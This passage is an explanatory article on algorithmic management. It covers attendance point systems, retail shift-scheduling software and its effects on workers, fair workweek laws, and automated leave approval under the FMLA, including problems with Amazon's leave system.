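# Software That Decides Leave, Schedules and Performance: Algorithmic Management and Its Effects on Workers

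## What algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to do some or all of a manager's tasks. The software may draw up next week's shifts, send a driver to the next address, refuse a request for a day off or issue a warning about lateness. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that 19% of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance.

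The term "algorithmic management" comes from research on ride-hailing. For *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and described how the apps did the work of a human manager by matching drivers with passengers, showing drivers where fares were high, and tracking performance through passengers' ratings. Their definition covered both the software and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support it, such as a company's policy on low ratings.

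Researchers have not settled on one definition. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, take a broad view that includes simple programs, and they point out that bureaucracies followed step-by-step procedures long before computers. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, include any software that fully or partly automates a manager's traditional tasks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published their survey of employers and summarised it in a policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The brief includes even tools that collect data about workers without processing them, so a simple time clock qualifies. Adoption figures depend on how broad the definition is. The OECD attributes its high adoption rates to its wide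 definition, whereas Eurofound's 19% covers performance monitoring alone.

### What the software takes over

An employer can hand one management function to software while people keep the rest. Riso and colleagues give examples from ordinary firms. The parcel company UPS allocates tasks with a program called ORION, which plans drivers' routes. Shops use products such as Dayforce to schedule staff to match expected demand. Home-care agencies monitor their carers with an electronic log of when and where each visit took place and what the carer did. In some restaurants diners rate their server on a tablet at the table, and some grocery-delivery apps use an algorithm to set pay according to the effort an order takes.

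Algorithmic management also includes approving leave and disciplining workers, with penalties ranging from a warning to the loss of shifts or the job. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, surveyed 70,316 people across the EU and asked workers whether their shifts could be "automatically cancelled or suspended" if their rating fell below a minimum.

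The OECD lists fifteen uses of algorithmic management: four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. According to Riso and colleagues, monitoring tends to collect more sensitive personal data, while evaluation is more likely to produce a biased or unfair penalty. The OECD's list omits leave approval, so an employer that used such software only for holiday requests would not count as a user of algorithmic management.

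### From a late arrival to a warning

In most of these functions, the software receives data and applies a rule or a model to produce an output, and then some action follows. Lateness is a good example because several employers publish their rules.

Suppose an employee of Cook County, the Illinois county that includes Chicago, is due at 8:00 and clocks in at 8:02. The data are the scheduled time and the actual time. Cook County's *Job Aid* for staff sets the rule, which gives one point to anyone who clocks in more than one minute and less than four hours late, so a two-minute delay earns the same point as a three-hour delay. The output is a balance that is one point higher. Points double on the day before or after a holiday, and each point lapses after 365 days. The system shows a message when a point accrues and again when the balance reaches certain levels, starting at six points. An employee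 can reach six points through six two-minute delays in a year, or three if they all fall next to a holiday.

Under Cook County's *Employee Time and Attendance Policy* (2020), the timekeeping system moves hourly staff into unpaid status once they are more than seven minutes late (the job aid gives the limit as six). They lose the pay unless a supervisor lets them cover the gap with accrued leave. The county's personnel rules govern discipline separately and allow penalties up to dismissal for lateness.

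Other employers can automate more of the process. The software company Unifocus, in its manual for the *Attendance screen*, gives an example in which five late arrivals trigger a warning letter. Kronos' *Attendance discipline level policies*, a manual for another widely used system, explains how an employer chooses how many incidents carry no penalty and whether later ones add points, alert someone, or move the worker straight to a higher level of discipline. Any such program could apply the disciplinary scale used by the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. According to UAB's *What is the hospital point system*, five incidents bring a documented verbal warning, six a written warning, seven a second written warning, and eight termination.

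People can step in, though usually after the software has acted. Cook County lets staff arrive up to ten minutes late twice a month if they make up the time, but the system still adds a point, which a timekeeper has to remove by hand. The *Quick Guide* for managers at Vanderbilt, an American university, explains how to delete a lateness flag and advises them to leave a comment saying why. Vanderbilt's unionised staff get a point only if they are at least five minutes late, so the employee who arrived at 8:02 would not have received one there. Someone in each organisation chose the threshold that the software applies.

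### Kinds of software and levels of authority

Attendance points are an example of *fixed rules*, where somebody has written every condition in advance and the same input always gives the same output. A *statistical model* makes estimates from past data. It might use two years of clock-in records to estimate how likely a particular worker is to miss next Saturday's shift, and its estimates change as new records come in. An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that takes actions over time towards a goal. An agent told to keep shifts covered could read the attendance records, write to a late worker and offer the Saturday shift to somebody else. AI agents have already managed two real shops.

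These systems differ in how easily a person can check their results. A worker can recompute a rule-based attendance balance by hand, and Riso and colleagues describe rule-based systems as easier to audit than systems that learn. With a model, even the manager may be unable to say why one worker's risk score is higher than another's. An agent may leave a readable log, but the same instruction can lead it to different actions on different days.

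How advanced software is tends to be a poor guide to how much power the employer has given it. Software may only *inform*, as when a dashboard shows a manager who was late. It may *recommend*, so that a person must accept the output before it takes effect. Or it may *decide*, making an automated decision that takes effect without a person having judged the case. A practical test is what happens if nobody acts. If a proposed warning lapses unless a manager signs it, it is a recommendation. If it goes out on Friday unless a manager stops it, it is an automated decision, whatever the vendor calls it. Cook County's point is also an automated decision, although it may be corrected later.

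Human review means that a person with the authority, time and information to change the result examines it. In practice, any of these can be missing. For example, a supervisor who approves forty proposed warnings in ten minutes has the authority to change them but too little time to examine them.

A simple rule with full authority can matter more to a worker than a sophisticated model that only advises, as the case of Ibrahim Diallo shows. Diallo lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. *This man was fired by a computer*, a commentary in The Conversation, explains that several automated systems then did what their designers had set them to do when a contract ends. His security pass stopped working and his logins failed. In a 2018 news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Diallo recalls that his recruiter promised to sort it out,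 and that the next day two people arrived with an emailed order to escort him from the building. Neither his manager nor the director could stop the process, though it used nothing more complicated than a date and a status field. His manager could have said no if a model, however advanced, had only recommended ending the contract.

A clerical error led to Diallo's dismissal because his managers could not intervene. The commentary instead blames the absence of AI and suggests that a smarter system might have caught the mistake. It might have, but if managers could not overrule that system either, Diallo would have been just as stuck when it made an error.

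Tools that only advise managers can also harm workers. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), concludes that most current tools in Europe assist managers without fully automating their decisions, but still often increase work intensity. Work intensity is the effort demanded per hour, which rises with faster work, fewer pauses or tighter targets. A screen that ranks a team by calls answered only provides information, but people may still skip their breaks because of it. A tool's level of authority is therefore a much better guide to how badly a single error can hurt a worker than to the daily pressure the tool creates.

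### Autonomy, wellbeing and fairness

Autonomy is how much control workers have over the order, method, pace and hours of their work. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, lists signs of autonomy that an outsider could observe, including freedom over one's schedule and the ability to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. Company logs could show the second, for example through how often drivers leave the suggested route. In most studies, researchers instead ask workers, typically whether they can change the order of their tasks or the speed at which they work.

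Such questions can overlap with the questions about software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues counted it as algorithmic management when a device automatically sets how fast someone must complete tasks. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the same survey and found that reduced discretion was most strongly linked to software that directs how people carry out tasks and how fast. Part of that link is nearly true by definition, since workers don't choose their pace when a device sets it.

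Wellbeing covers how workers feel and how healthy they are. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires on stress, exhaustion and job satisfaction, and sometimes with records of injuries or sick leave. Eurofound uses the term job strain for when a job's demands exceed its resources, such as autonomy, support from the organisation and the chance to use one's skills. By this definition, two workers with the same targets can have different levels of strain if one has more help in meeting them.

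Fairness comes in two kinds. Distributive fairness concerns whether shifts, tasks, pay or penalties are fairly shared. Researchers can study it by counting who gets the weekend shifts or warnings in company records, or by asking workers whether they got what they deserved. Procedural fairness concerns whether the process behind a decision was consistent, explained and open to challenge. Researchers usually study it by having workers rate statements about the process.

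A fair procedure can produce an unfair outcome, as Cook County's lateness rule shows. The county applies a published rule to everyone in the same way. But an employee who depends on an unreliable bus will collect more points than a colleague who drives, for the same effort to be on time, and may reasonably call the result unfair. If a sympathetic timekeeper deletes some of those points, the outcome improves but the rule is applied less consistently, because the next timekeeper may be less sympathetic.

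### Correlation and cause

Much of the evidence on algorithmic management comes from surveys, in which workers under such software tend to report worse conditions. Eurofound, for instance, finds more job strain among employees whose performance is monitored by software. This correlation could arise because monitoring causes strain or because firms buy monitoring software for jobs that were already stressful.

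A small invented example shows how misleading this can be. A call centre has 200 staff. Half handle complaints and rate their stress at 7 out of 10; half take bookings and rate it at 4. The company buys monitoring software that has no effect whatever on stress, and installs it for 80 of the complaints staff and 20 of the bookings staff. Average stress among the monitored is now 6.4, and among the unmonitored 4.6. A survey would find a gap of 1.8 points. In general,

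observed gap = effect of the software + gap that would have existed anyway,

and here the first term is zero. The error can run the other way too. If the software really added a full point of stress, but the company had put it mainly in the calm department (80 bookings staff and 20 complaints staff), the monitored would average 5.6 and the others 6.4. Harmful software would look soothing.

Random assignment removes the problem by letting chance decide who gets the software. With about 50 people from each department in each group, both groups would have started at about 5.5, and the software would have caused any sizeable difference afterwards. Survey analysts try to achieve the same thing by comparing workers in similar jobs, such as complaints staff with other complaints staff. That works perfectly in the example but less well in real data, because a survey rarely records everything that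 led a firm to buy the software, such as a failing branch or a bad relationship between managers and staff.

Riso and colleagues report a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, that combined 63 studies of electronic monitoring. It found no average gain in performance, along with lower job satisfaction and more stress. Pooling studies gives a steadier estimate than any one study, but does not by itself remove bias that the studies share.

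Experiments are often short and small, and a participant managed by software for an hour does not depend on the job for a living. Surveys cover real jobs in dozens of countries. Some researchers therefore take a middle way and compare real workplaces that install the software at different times. If a chain puts scheduling software into half of its shops in March and the rest in September, researchers can use the later shops to estimate what would have happened over the summer without it. The comparison fails if the chain began with the shops that were in trouble.

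## Shift-scheduling software in shops and restaurants

Shops and restaurants pay most of their staff by the hour, but customers don't arrive at an even rate, so whoever sets the shifts has to guess how busy each hour will be. Scheduling software estimates this from past data and then looks for the cheapest way to staff each hour. Chains often use it for just-in-time scheduling, setting and changing shifts at short notice to match forecast demand. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, women of colour are especially likely to work such schedules.

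### From a forecast to a rota

In *Labor Optimization Machine Learning Process*, Workday, a maker of personnel software, describes the first steps of scheduling. The program looks for trends in an employer's historical data and builds a statistical model of demand. Managers can adjust the result by hand. Workday's *Labor Demand Forecasting* also mentions multipliers for seasonal changes or particular events, and daily or weekly labour budgets. One button then turns the finished forecast into a staffing plan, overwriting any existing plan.

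Suppose a small shop opens for four hours and expects 20, 60, 60 and 20 customers. One worker can serve 20 customers an hour, so the shop needs one, three, three and one people. The software now decides how many people to put on each possible shift. It tries to

minimise the total hours paid, while keeping people present ≥ people needed in every hour.

Scheduling software must respect legal limits, such as rest between shifts, and each worker's availability, which excludes approved time off.

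The shop needs at least eight worker-hours. A rota can use exactly eight if one person works all four hours and two more come in for the busy two hours in the middle. But a two-hour shift may barely cover the bus fare, so suppose the law or a union agreement sets a minimum shift of four hours. Every shift now lasts the whole day, so the three people needed at the peak are also there for the quiet hours, and the total rises by 50% to 12 worker-hours. An employer that looks only at its wage bill will want the short shifts.

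With four hours and three workers, a person could find these answers on paper. A large store has dozens of staff with different availability, so there are far more possible rotas than a person could compare.

### Who pays when the forecast falls

On the morning itself, rain lowers the forecast to 20, 40, 40 and 20 customers. The shop now needs only six worker-hours, so one of the two-hour shifts is unnecessary. The wage is $15 an hour, and the outcome depends on what the shop is allowed to do about the extra shift.

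| Rule | Total wages the shop pays | What the worker on that shift gets |
|---|---|---|
| The shop may cancel for free | $90 | $0 |
| The shop must pay half of the lost hours | $105 | $15 |
| The shop may not cancel | $120 | $30 |

The bad forecast costs $30 in every case, and the rule determines who pays it. When the shop can cancel hours without paying for them, the worker loses the full $30, plus the cost of any childcare already booked. A minimum shift alone does not solve this problem, because a shop with three people on four-hour shifts could send one of them home, and that person would lose $60.

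Half pay can also change whether the shop cancels. Suppose a worker in a quiet shop earns it $10 an hour by tidying shelves and helping the odd customer. If cancelling is free, the shop saves the $15 hourly wage and gains $5 by cancelling. If it owes half pay, it saves only $7.50 and loses $2.50 by cancelling. The software can make this comparison only if somebody has given it the $10 figure, which most shops would struggle to estimate. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the operations researcher Marshall Fisher, who says that a retailer can measure its payroll every week but can hardly measure how much revenue its staff bring in. A program that values the worker's time in a quiet hour at zero will recommend cancelling even when the shop owes half pay.

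### Unstable hours, sleep and money

The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett lead the Shift Project, which surveys hourly workers at large American chains. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports that 59% of service workers regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules in 2023 to 2025. In the month before the survey, employers had changed the timing of a shift for 63% of workers and cancelled a shift for 15%. Of those surveyed, 26% had worked on call and 42% had worked a "clopening", closing at night and opening the next morning.

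The project recruits through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and only about 1.1% of people who see one complete the survey. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, report that the answers on wages and scheduling closely match those in government surveys, which makes a large distortion less likely. The project's surveys measure schedules but not whether software set them, so a worker who gets three days' notice may have a manager who writes the rota by hand.

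An early paper from the project, *Schedule instability and unpredictability* (2016), drew on 6,476 retail workers and found more money trouble and psychological distress among those with unstable hours. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2018) found that unstable schedules were more strongly linked to distress, poor sleep and unhappiness than low wages were. Conflict between work and home accounted for more of that link than money did. *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* found that clopenings, last-minute changes and a lack of control over the schedule were each more strongly linked to poor sleep than having a young child was. Being on call, or having less than a week's notice, had a weaker link with poor sleep than having a young child did.

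These are correlations, and jobs with unstable hours also tend to have low pay and high turnover. Better evidence of cause comes from an experiment inside one company and from comparisons of workers before and after a change in the law.

### The experiment at Gap

Gap, an American clothing chain, scheduled its staff much as other retailers did. The finance department forecast sales, and head office used the forecast to give each store a budget of hours. Scheduling software then assigned staff to those hours based on when they had said they were free. Workers could usually rule out hours when they couldn't work but had little say over which of their available hours they were given.

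Williams and colleagues persuaded the managers of 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago to take part in an experiment from November 2015 to August 2016. They randomly assigned 25 of the stores to treatment or control. The other three had already tried the new practices and kept them, so the treatment group had 19 stores and the control group had 9. Gap had just required all its stores in the country to post schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the effect of further changes.

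Managers in the treatment stores tried to give each person similar days and times from week to week, and to standardise shift start and end times. They offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, without a firm guarantee. Staff got an app for swapping shifts, and Gap paid for extra hours in 13 stores that the researchers judged understaffed. Both groups of stores kept using the scheduling software.

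Schedules became only slightly steadier. In the best quarter, the chance that two of a worker's shifts fell at the same time of day was 66% in treatment stores and 62% in control stores. During the treatment, 41% of shifts began or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time, compared with 46% otherwise. The average worker got no extra hours. In that best quarter, staff in treatment stores worked about 90 minutes a week less than staff in control stores, though about half of Gap's part-timers wanted more work.

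Yet median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. The researchers estimated the extra revenue at $2.9 million over 35 weeks. The journal version, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), reports a smaller sales gain of 3.3%, along with a 1.8% fall in labour and a 5.1% rise in productivity. Gap spent only about $31,200 on additional staff, which is unlikely to explain the gain by itself. Because the stores adopted all the practices at once, nobody can tell which of them worked. The managers had also volunteered, so a chain that forced the same practices on reluctant managers might see smaller gains.

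The health benefits were smaller. The research centre WorkLife Law (2019) found that workers rated their sleep 6–8% better on average, but the evidence on stress and financial insecurity was mixed. The centre found few average effects overall, perhaps because schedules had changed so little. Only about half of the staff answered each survey.

### Laws that put a price on changes

Gap chose to change its schedules, but since 2015 nine American cities and counties and the state of Oregon have passed "fair workweek" laws that require large chains to change theirs. According to Schneider and Harknett's review, these laws typically require employers to post schedules in advance, usually by 14 days, and to pay extra if they change them later. Seattle and Oregon, for example, require half pay for hours that an employer cuts, as in the second row of the table above. Most of the laws also let workers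 refuse a clopening. None of these rules prevents a chain from using scheduling software.

Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, evaluated Seattle's scheduling law, which took effect in 2017. They surveyed 754 covered workers before the law, 747 in the first year after it and 441 in the second. For comparison, they surveyed thousands of workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the other cities from the change in Seattle. Last-minute changes without pay, for instance, fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 elsewhere, so they estimated that the law reduced such changes by 13 points.

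Under Seattle's law, the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 11 percentage points. The share reporting good sleep also rose by 11 points, and the share reporting happiness rose by 7. The share suffering a material hardship, such as trouble affording food or housing, fell by 10 points. The law had no detectable effect on psychological distress. These estimates assume that Seattle would otherwise have followed the same path as the other cities, which the researchers could not check because they had no data from earlier years. They did find that schedules in places without such laws stayed equally unpredictable from 2017 to 2019, which gives the assumption some support.

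They estimate that ending unpredictability altogether would raise the share of workers with good sleep from 31% to 80%, but this result deserves less trust than their others. Seattle's law cut the average worker's score by half a point on a scale of six kinds of unpredictability. Ending unpredictability would cut it by three points, so they assume that a change six times larger than the one they observed would work in the same way.

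For *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022) recruited about one in six of the retail and food workers with young children in Emeryville, a small city next to Oakland. The workers answered questions by text message every day during three 30-day periods, before and after the law, which gave 6,059 daily reports. About 58% worked for employers covered by the law, and the rest worked for firms too small to be covered.

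Equitable Growth's *New research shows Fair Workweek laws ensure workers have more predictable schedules* reports that before the law, workers at large firms had a schedule change on 13.8% of days, against 10.4% at small firms. After the law, surprise shifts at the large firms fell from 1.5% of days to 0.3%. The law cut the chance of any schedule change on a given day by about 4 percentage points. Parents also had less trouble sleeping, though their mood did not detectably improve. They worked fewer but longer days, for about the same total hours. With only 78 people in the main analysis, the study could easily have missed a modest loss or gain in hours.

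Schneider and colleagues later used 87,123 survey responses from 2017 to 2023 to study five scheduling laws together, in Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. The share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 13 percentage points from a base of 45%. "Clopenings", in which a worker closes one night and opens the next morning, fell by 8 points, and changes to shift times fell by about 7. The researchers found no significant effect on cancelled shifts, on-call work or weekly hours, and no sign that employers cut wages or benefits to offset the cost.

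Results varied widely between cities. Notice improved by about 25 points in New York and by 5 in Philadelphia. In Chicago, where the law arrived during the pandemic, timing changes and cancellations rose slightly. The researchers suspect that enforcement explains much of this variation, since New York has won the largest settlements from employers, but they did not measure it directly. *How are Municipal Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground* (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025) compared workers in Seattle, New York and Chicago with workers just outside each city, and instead found that Seattle accounted for most of the improvement in notice. This comparison is the weaker of the two because it had no data from before the laws, but most of the New York and Chicago respondents still got less than two weeks' notice.

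Critics expected employers to respond to the laws by offering fewer hours, and one study supports them. The economist Aaron Yelowitz, using government survey data, found a 9-point rise in part-time work under four of the laws. Schneider and Harknett object that the data don't clearly show which workers the laws cover. They are not neutral, since they wrote or co-wrote three of the nine studies in their review, but most of the other evidence supports them. Studies of New York and Oregon found no effect on total employment, though in Oregon men gained some work and women lost some. Hiring fell by 12% at three chains in Philadelphia. Records from the same chains show that workers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles learned their shifts earlier under the laws, but the days and times were as erratic as before.

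### When managers override the rota

In most shops, managers can change the software's rota before posting it, and many do. Gap managers told Williams and colleagues that the program ignored skill, so two people on the floor at noon would satisfy its formula even if neither could work the till.

Lau (2026), in *Why Your Best Managers Ignore Your Scheduling System*, describes the same pattern in restaurants, writing that the managers who rewrite the rota most are often the experienced ones who run the best branches. Lau writes for a company that sells scheduling software and wants managers to edit less, which makes the admission somewhat credible, but gives no data. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, provides data on how managers can raise a store's productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff.

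The Gap experiment gives further support, because managers in the treatment stores more often than not overrode part or all of the software's schedule to make shifts steadier, and sales in those stores rose. Managers in the control stores could also override the software, so the gain probably came from using that discretion to make shifts steadier, which the software was not set up to do.

Overrides are less likely to help when managers make them for reasons other than knowledge of the shop. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that at the fashion chain Zara, where software recommends prices, most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. A manager's workload has no bearing on the right price, so these overrides are unlikely to be improvements. Clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned led the managers who overrode most often to follow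 the recommendations more closely.

Self-protection is another motive. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* relays a 2026 report that Amazon's warehouse managers repeatedly rejected an AI system's staffing recommendations, especially when they feared that having too few workers would hurt their own area's productivity. They may have been right about their area, but if each manager keeps spare staff, another part of the building may have too few workers, and the manager responsible will not see the shortage.

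Overrides also affect who gets the good shifts. A manager who can rewrite the rota can reward a hard worker or a friend. At Gap, the 77 part-timers whom managers chose for the 20-hour offer were older and had worked there longer, but were no more likely to be men or white. The lack of a difference by sex or race is mildly reassuring, although the managers knew that researchers were watching and may have chosen differently because of it.

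### The cost target and the software

One objection to this line of research is that employers cause unstable hours by trying to pay for as little labour as possible, and that the software only does the calculations.

Gap provides good evidence for the objection. Head office set each store's hours, and a manager who exceeded them could expect an email to the whole district with the store highlighted in red. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. The managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions at the last minute, sent wrong information about deliveries and scheduled visits from executives. Forecasting software could not have removed this variation. The scheduling software had also produced on-call shifts because the company allowed it to. When Gap decided to end these shifts, it changed the software so that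 managers could not enter them, and the practice stopped at once.

The effects of the laws support the same conclusion. The laws make late schedule changes more expensive for employers without regulating the software, and late changes become less common.

A labour-cost target does less harm to workers when changing shifts takes effort. A manager with a paper rota who learns at 10 a.m. that the afternoon will be quiet has to rework the shifts, check who is free and telephone people. Many would not bother to do this to save two hours' wages. Software can recalculate the rota in moments and message everyone. Harknett and colleagues therefore write that scheduling algorithms "facilitated" precarious schedules, a weaker claim than saying the algorithms caused them.

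Staff using Gap's shift-swapping app completed almost a quarter of their swaps within five minutes of posting a shift. Easy changes served the workers here, since 62% of part-timers with access used the app and staff in treatment stores reported more say over which days they worked. Users also lost some income, as they worked about an hour less than scheduled in the weeks when they used the app. Whether quick changes are good for workers depends a great deal on who may start them and who may refuse them.

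The software's design also affects how steady shifts are. Gap's managers complained that they couldn't copy one week's rota into the next without overriding the program, which took time. Steady shifts were therefore more work for them than unsteady ones, whatever head office wanted. Williams and colleagues trace such design choices to the origins of the algorithms, which operations researchers first developed to schedule factory machines.

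Neither side can measure how much of the problem its explanation accounts for. That would require comparing shops with the same budget and the same pressure from above, some with the software and some without, and both groups of Gap stores had it. The most reasonable reading is that the target gives employers a motive to change schedules and the software makes the changes easy, so either a different target or making schedule changes more expensive for employers would help.

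Better forecasting can make shifts more or less stable. An AI system that predicts demand accurately two weeks ahead lets a shop post a rota and leave it unchanged. If it is accurate only two hours ahead, the shop has more reason to change shifts that afternoon. Researchers can also change what the software optimises. *A Multi-Strategy Crested Porcupine Optimizer for Work–Family Resource Allocation* (2026) applies a search algorithm to family-friendly rotas, on the argument that an employer uses the rota to distribute conflict between work and home across its staff. Similarly, software that minimises a shop's wage bill could add a penalty for each late shift change, though someone at the company would have to choose the size of the penalty.

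## Automated decisions on leave and absence

A scheduling program needs a list of who will be away before it can draw up a rota. Managers have traditionally approved or refused leave requests by looking at the calendar, but leave software decides them by checking each one against rules the employer has set.

### How software decides a request

Suppose a warehouse worker uses her phone to ask for a Friday in August off. A typical program first checks whether she has enough holiday left. It then checks whether the employer has blocked the date, as shops often do before Christmas, and whether enough people would remain on the shift without her. If several people want the same day, it may rank them by length of service. Finally, it approves the request, refuses it or passes it to a person.

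Paycom, an American maker of payroll and personnel software, sells a tool that decides leave requests in real time. According to Paycom's *AI Use Cases in HR*, the employer sets the criteria once, which can include staffing needs, the number of consecutive days, hours worked and seniority. An approval then goes straight into payroll and the schedule. Paycom markets the tool as AI, but it makes these automated decisions by applying fixed rules.

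The tool can also refuse a last-minute request from somebody who has already resigned. If an employee has a recent write-up, the tool can send the request to a person to decide. This may not protect the employee, because a manager who has just read the write-up may be less generous than the rule.

Paycom's performance figures come from studies it commissioned. One, by the consultancy EY, found that a manual review of a time-off request can cost a company $12.15. Another, by Forrester Consulting, estimated that the tool saves every manager nearly a working week a year and avoids 240 hours of overtime. Forrester calculated these results for a composite company based on interviews with clients. The advertised three-year return of "up to 821%" is the top of a range that starts at 102%. The figures cover employers' time and money, not whether workers got more of the days off they asked for.

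Workers can still benefit from automated leave decisions. Someone who gets an answer in seconds can book a flight that evening. Stein points out in *AI and leaves administration* that software's decisions are also free of grudges against particular employees and mistakes from fatigue.

### Three requests for two places

The choice of rule matters most when too many people want the same day off, such as when an employer lets two people be off on each shift and three ask for the same Saturday.

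| Worker | Asked on | Years of service | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 March | 1 | Sister's wedding |
| Beth | 2 March | 12 | Weekend at the coast |
| Carla | 9 March | 5 | Hospital treatment |

A first-come rule refuses Carla, a seniority rule refuses Amir, and a rule based on need refuses Beth.

First come, first served is the easiest rule to check, but it favours people who can plan early. A parent waiting for the school calendar will lose out repeatedly. Seniority rewards loyalty, but the newest worker may be refused every Christmas for years. Paycom argues that a seniority tiebreaker will survive "a fairness challenge" because the software applies it identically every time. That consistency answers a complaint about procedural fairness, but not a newcomer's complaint about distributive fairness.

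Granting leave by need, which looks like the kindest basis, requires somebody to decide that a wedding outranks a weekend away, and whether to ask for proof. Workers would have to tell their employer about their private lives, and those who exaggerate would have an advantage.

Answering requests instantly also limits which rules an employer can use. When Amir applies on 1 March, nobody else has asked, so the software approves his request. Beth gets the second place the next day. Carla applies a week later and would rank ahead of Amir under a seniority rule, but the software could apply that rule only by taking back a day it had already granted. An employer that wants seniority to count must collect requests until a closing date, or reserve popular dates in advance for people with a certain length of service. Otherwise, real-time approval amounts to first-come, first-served, even if the software's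 settings include other rules.

### When the absence is medical

Carla should perhaps never have had to compete with the other two for leave. In the United States, the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible employees job-protected leave, which may be unpaid, for serious health conditions and certain family reasons. Employees generally qualify if they have worked for the employer for at least 12 months, have worked at least 1,250 hours in the past year, and work at a site where the employer has at least 50 employees within 75 miles. An employer cannot refuse them this leave because the calendar is full.

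Suppose Carla qualifies, but she picks "time off" in the app because it is at the top of the menu. The program finds two people already away and refuses her request. Every check worked as designed, but the system had recorded her request as ordinary leave. No later check can catch that error, because neither her balance nor the staffing count includes the reason for her absence. If she goes to hospital anyway, the attendance program will record that she didn't turn up.

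An employer can prevent most such errors by having the software ask for the reason first and send anything medical through a separate process. The employer must then decide whether Carla takes up one of the two places. If she does, Amir or Beth loses a day, and otherwise the shift runs one person short.

*Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (2024), a US Department of Labor bulletin for its field staff, describes several ways automated systems could break the law on medical leave. For instance, a timekeeping error can lead a program to wrongly deny leave. Suppose the records show that Carla worked 1,225 hours last year, 25 short of the 1,250 she needs to qualify. The timekeeping program deducts half an hour for lunch from every shift, but she worked through lunch on 60 days. Those 30 hours bring her total to 1,255, so she qualifies, but the leave program uses the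 lower figure and denies her request.

Software can also check workers' eligibility for leave too often. Once an employer has found a worker eligible, it is not allowed to check again for leave taken for the same reason until a new 12-month period begins. A program that repeated the check whenever a cancer patient booked a day of treatment might deny her leave because earlier treatment had reduced her working hours.

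Automated systems can also misapply deadlines. Employers must allow at least 15 calendar days for a medical certificate, and longer for someone who has tried in good faith and couldn't get it in time. A program that penalises everyone whose certificate hasn't arrived after 15 days denies some workers the extra time they are owed. The department acknowledged that people also make such mistakes, but warned that an automated system could repeat them across an entire workforce.

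The US Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* page lists the bulletin as withdrawn, because the department had issued it under an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the laws that the bulletin interpreted. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a law firm's note to employers, stresses that employment laws continue to apply to AI tools. Workers still have the same rights to medical leave, but they no longer have the department's explanation of how those rights apply when software handles a request.

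### Attendance points and pending leave

Points systems such as Cook County's can cover missed shifts as well as lateness. One advantage is that no manager has to judge whether a bad cold is a good enough excuse.

An attendance program records an unexcused absence when a worker hasn't clocked in and it has no approved leave on file for that day, so it mislabels leave if the approval arrives after the shift starts. Suppose an employer gives one point for each missed shift and dismisses people at eight, and a worker misses ten shifts for an operation. If her approval arrives after three shifts, she has three points that somebody needs to delete. If it takes two weeks, she reaches the dismissal threshold while her request is still pending. An employer can avoid this by suspending points until it has decided the request.

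The FMLA prohibits employers from giving workers attendance points for leave that it protects. New York State also bans points for legally protected absences, according to *Amazon Workers File Class Action Holding the Behemoth Accountable for its Treatment*, a statement from Better Balance, a legal charity that represents workers in several of the cases below.

Amazon's warehouses have given workers a balance of unpaid time off. The company deducts missed time from the balance, and workers who use it up can lose their jobs.

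### Amazon's leave system

The New York Times' *Inside Amazon’s Worst Human Resources Problem* (2021) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents. Current and former personnel staff told the paper that Amazon had fired workers on medical leave because attendance software wrongly marked them as no-shows. Amazon managed leave with programs from several companies, including Salesforce, Oracle and Kronos, that didn't connect properly. Employees had to enter many approved leaves by hand, which took 67 full-time staff in the autumn of 2020. Until they entered a leave, the attendance software recorded the worker's absence as unexplained.

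Amazon also underpaid workers on leave. Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma with a newborn baby, found $90 missing from a $540 payment and eventually emailed Jeff Bezos, the company's founder. Her email led to an internal investigation, which found that the underpayments had gone on for at least a year and a half. The problem may have affected 179 other warehouses.

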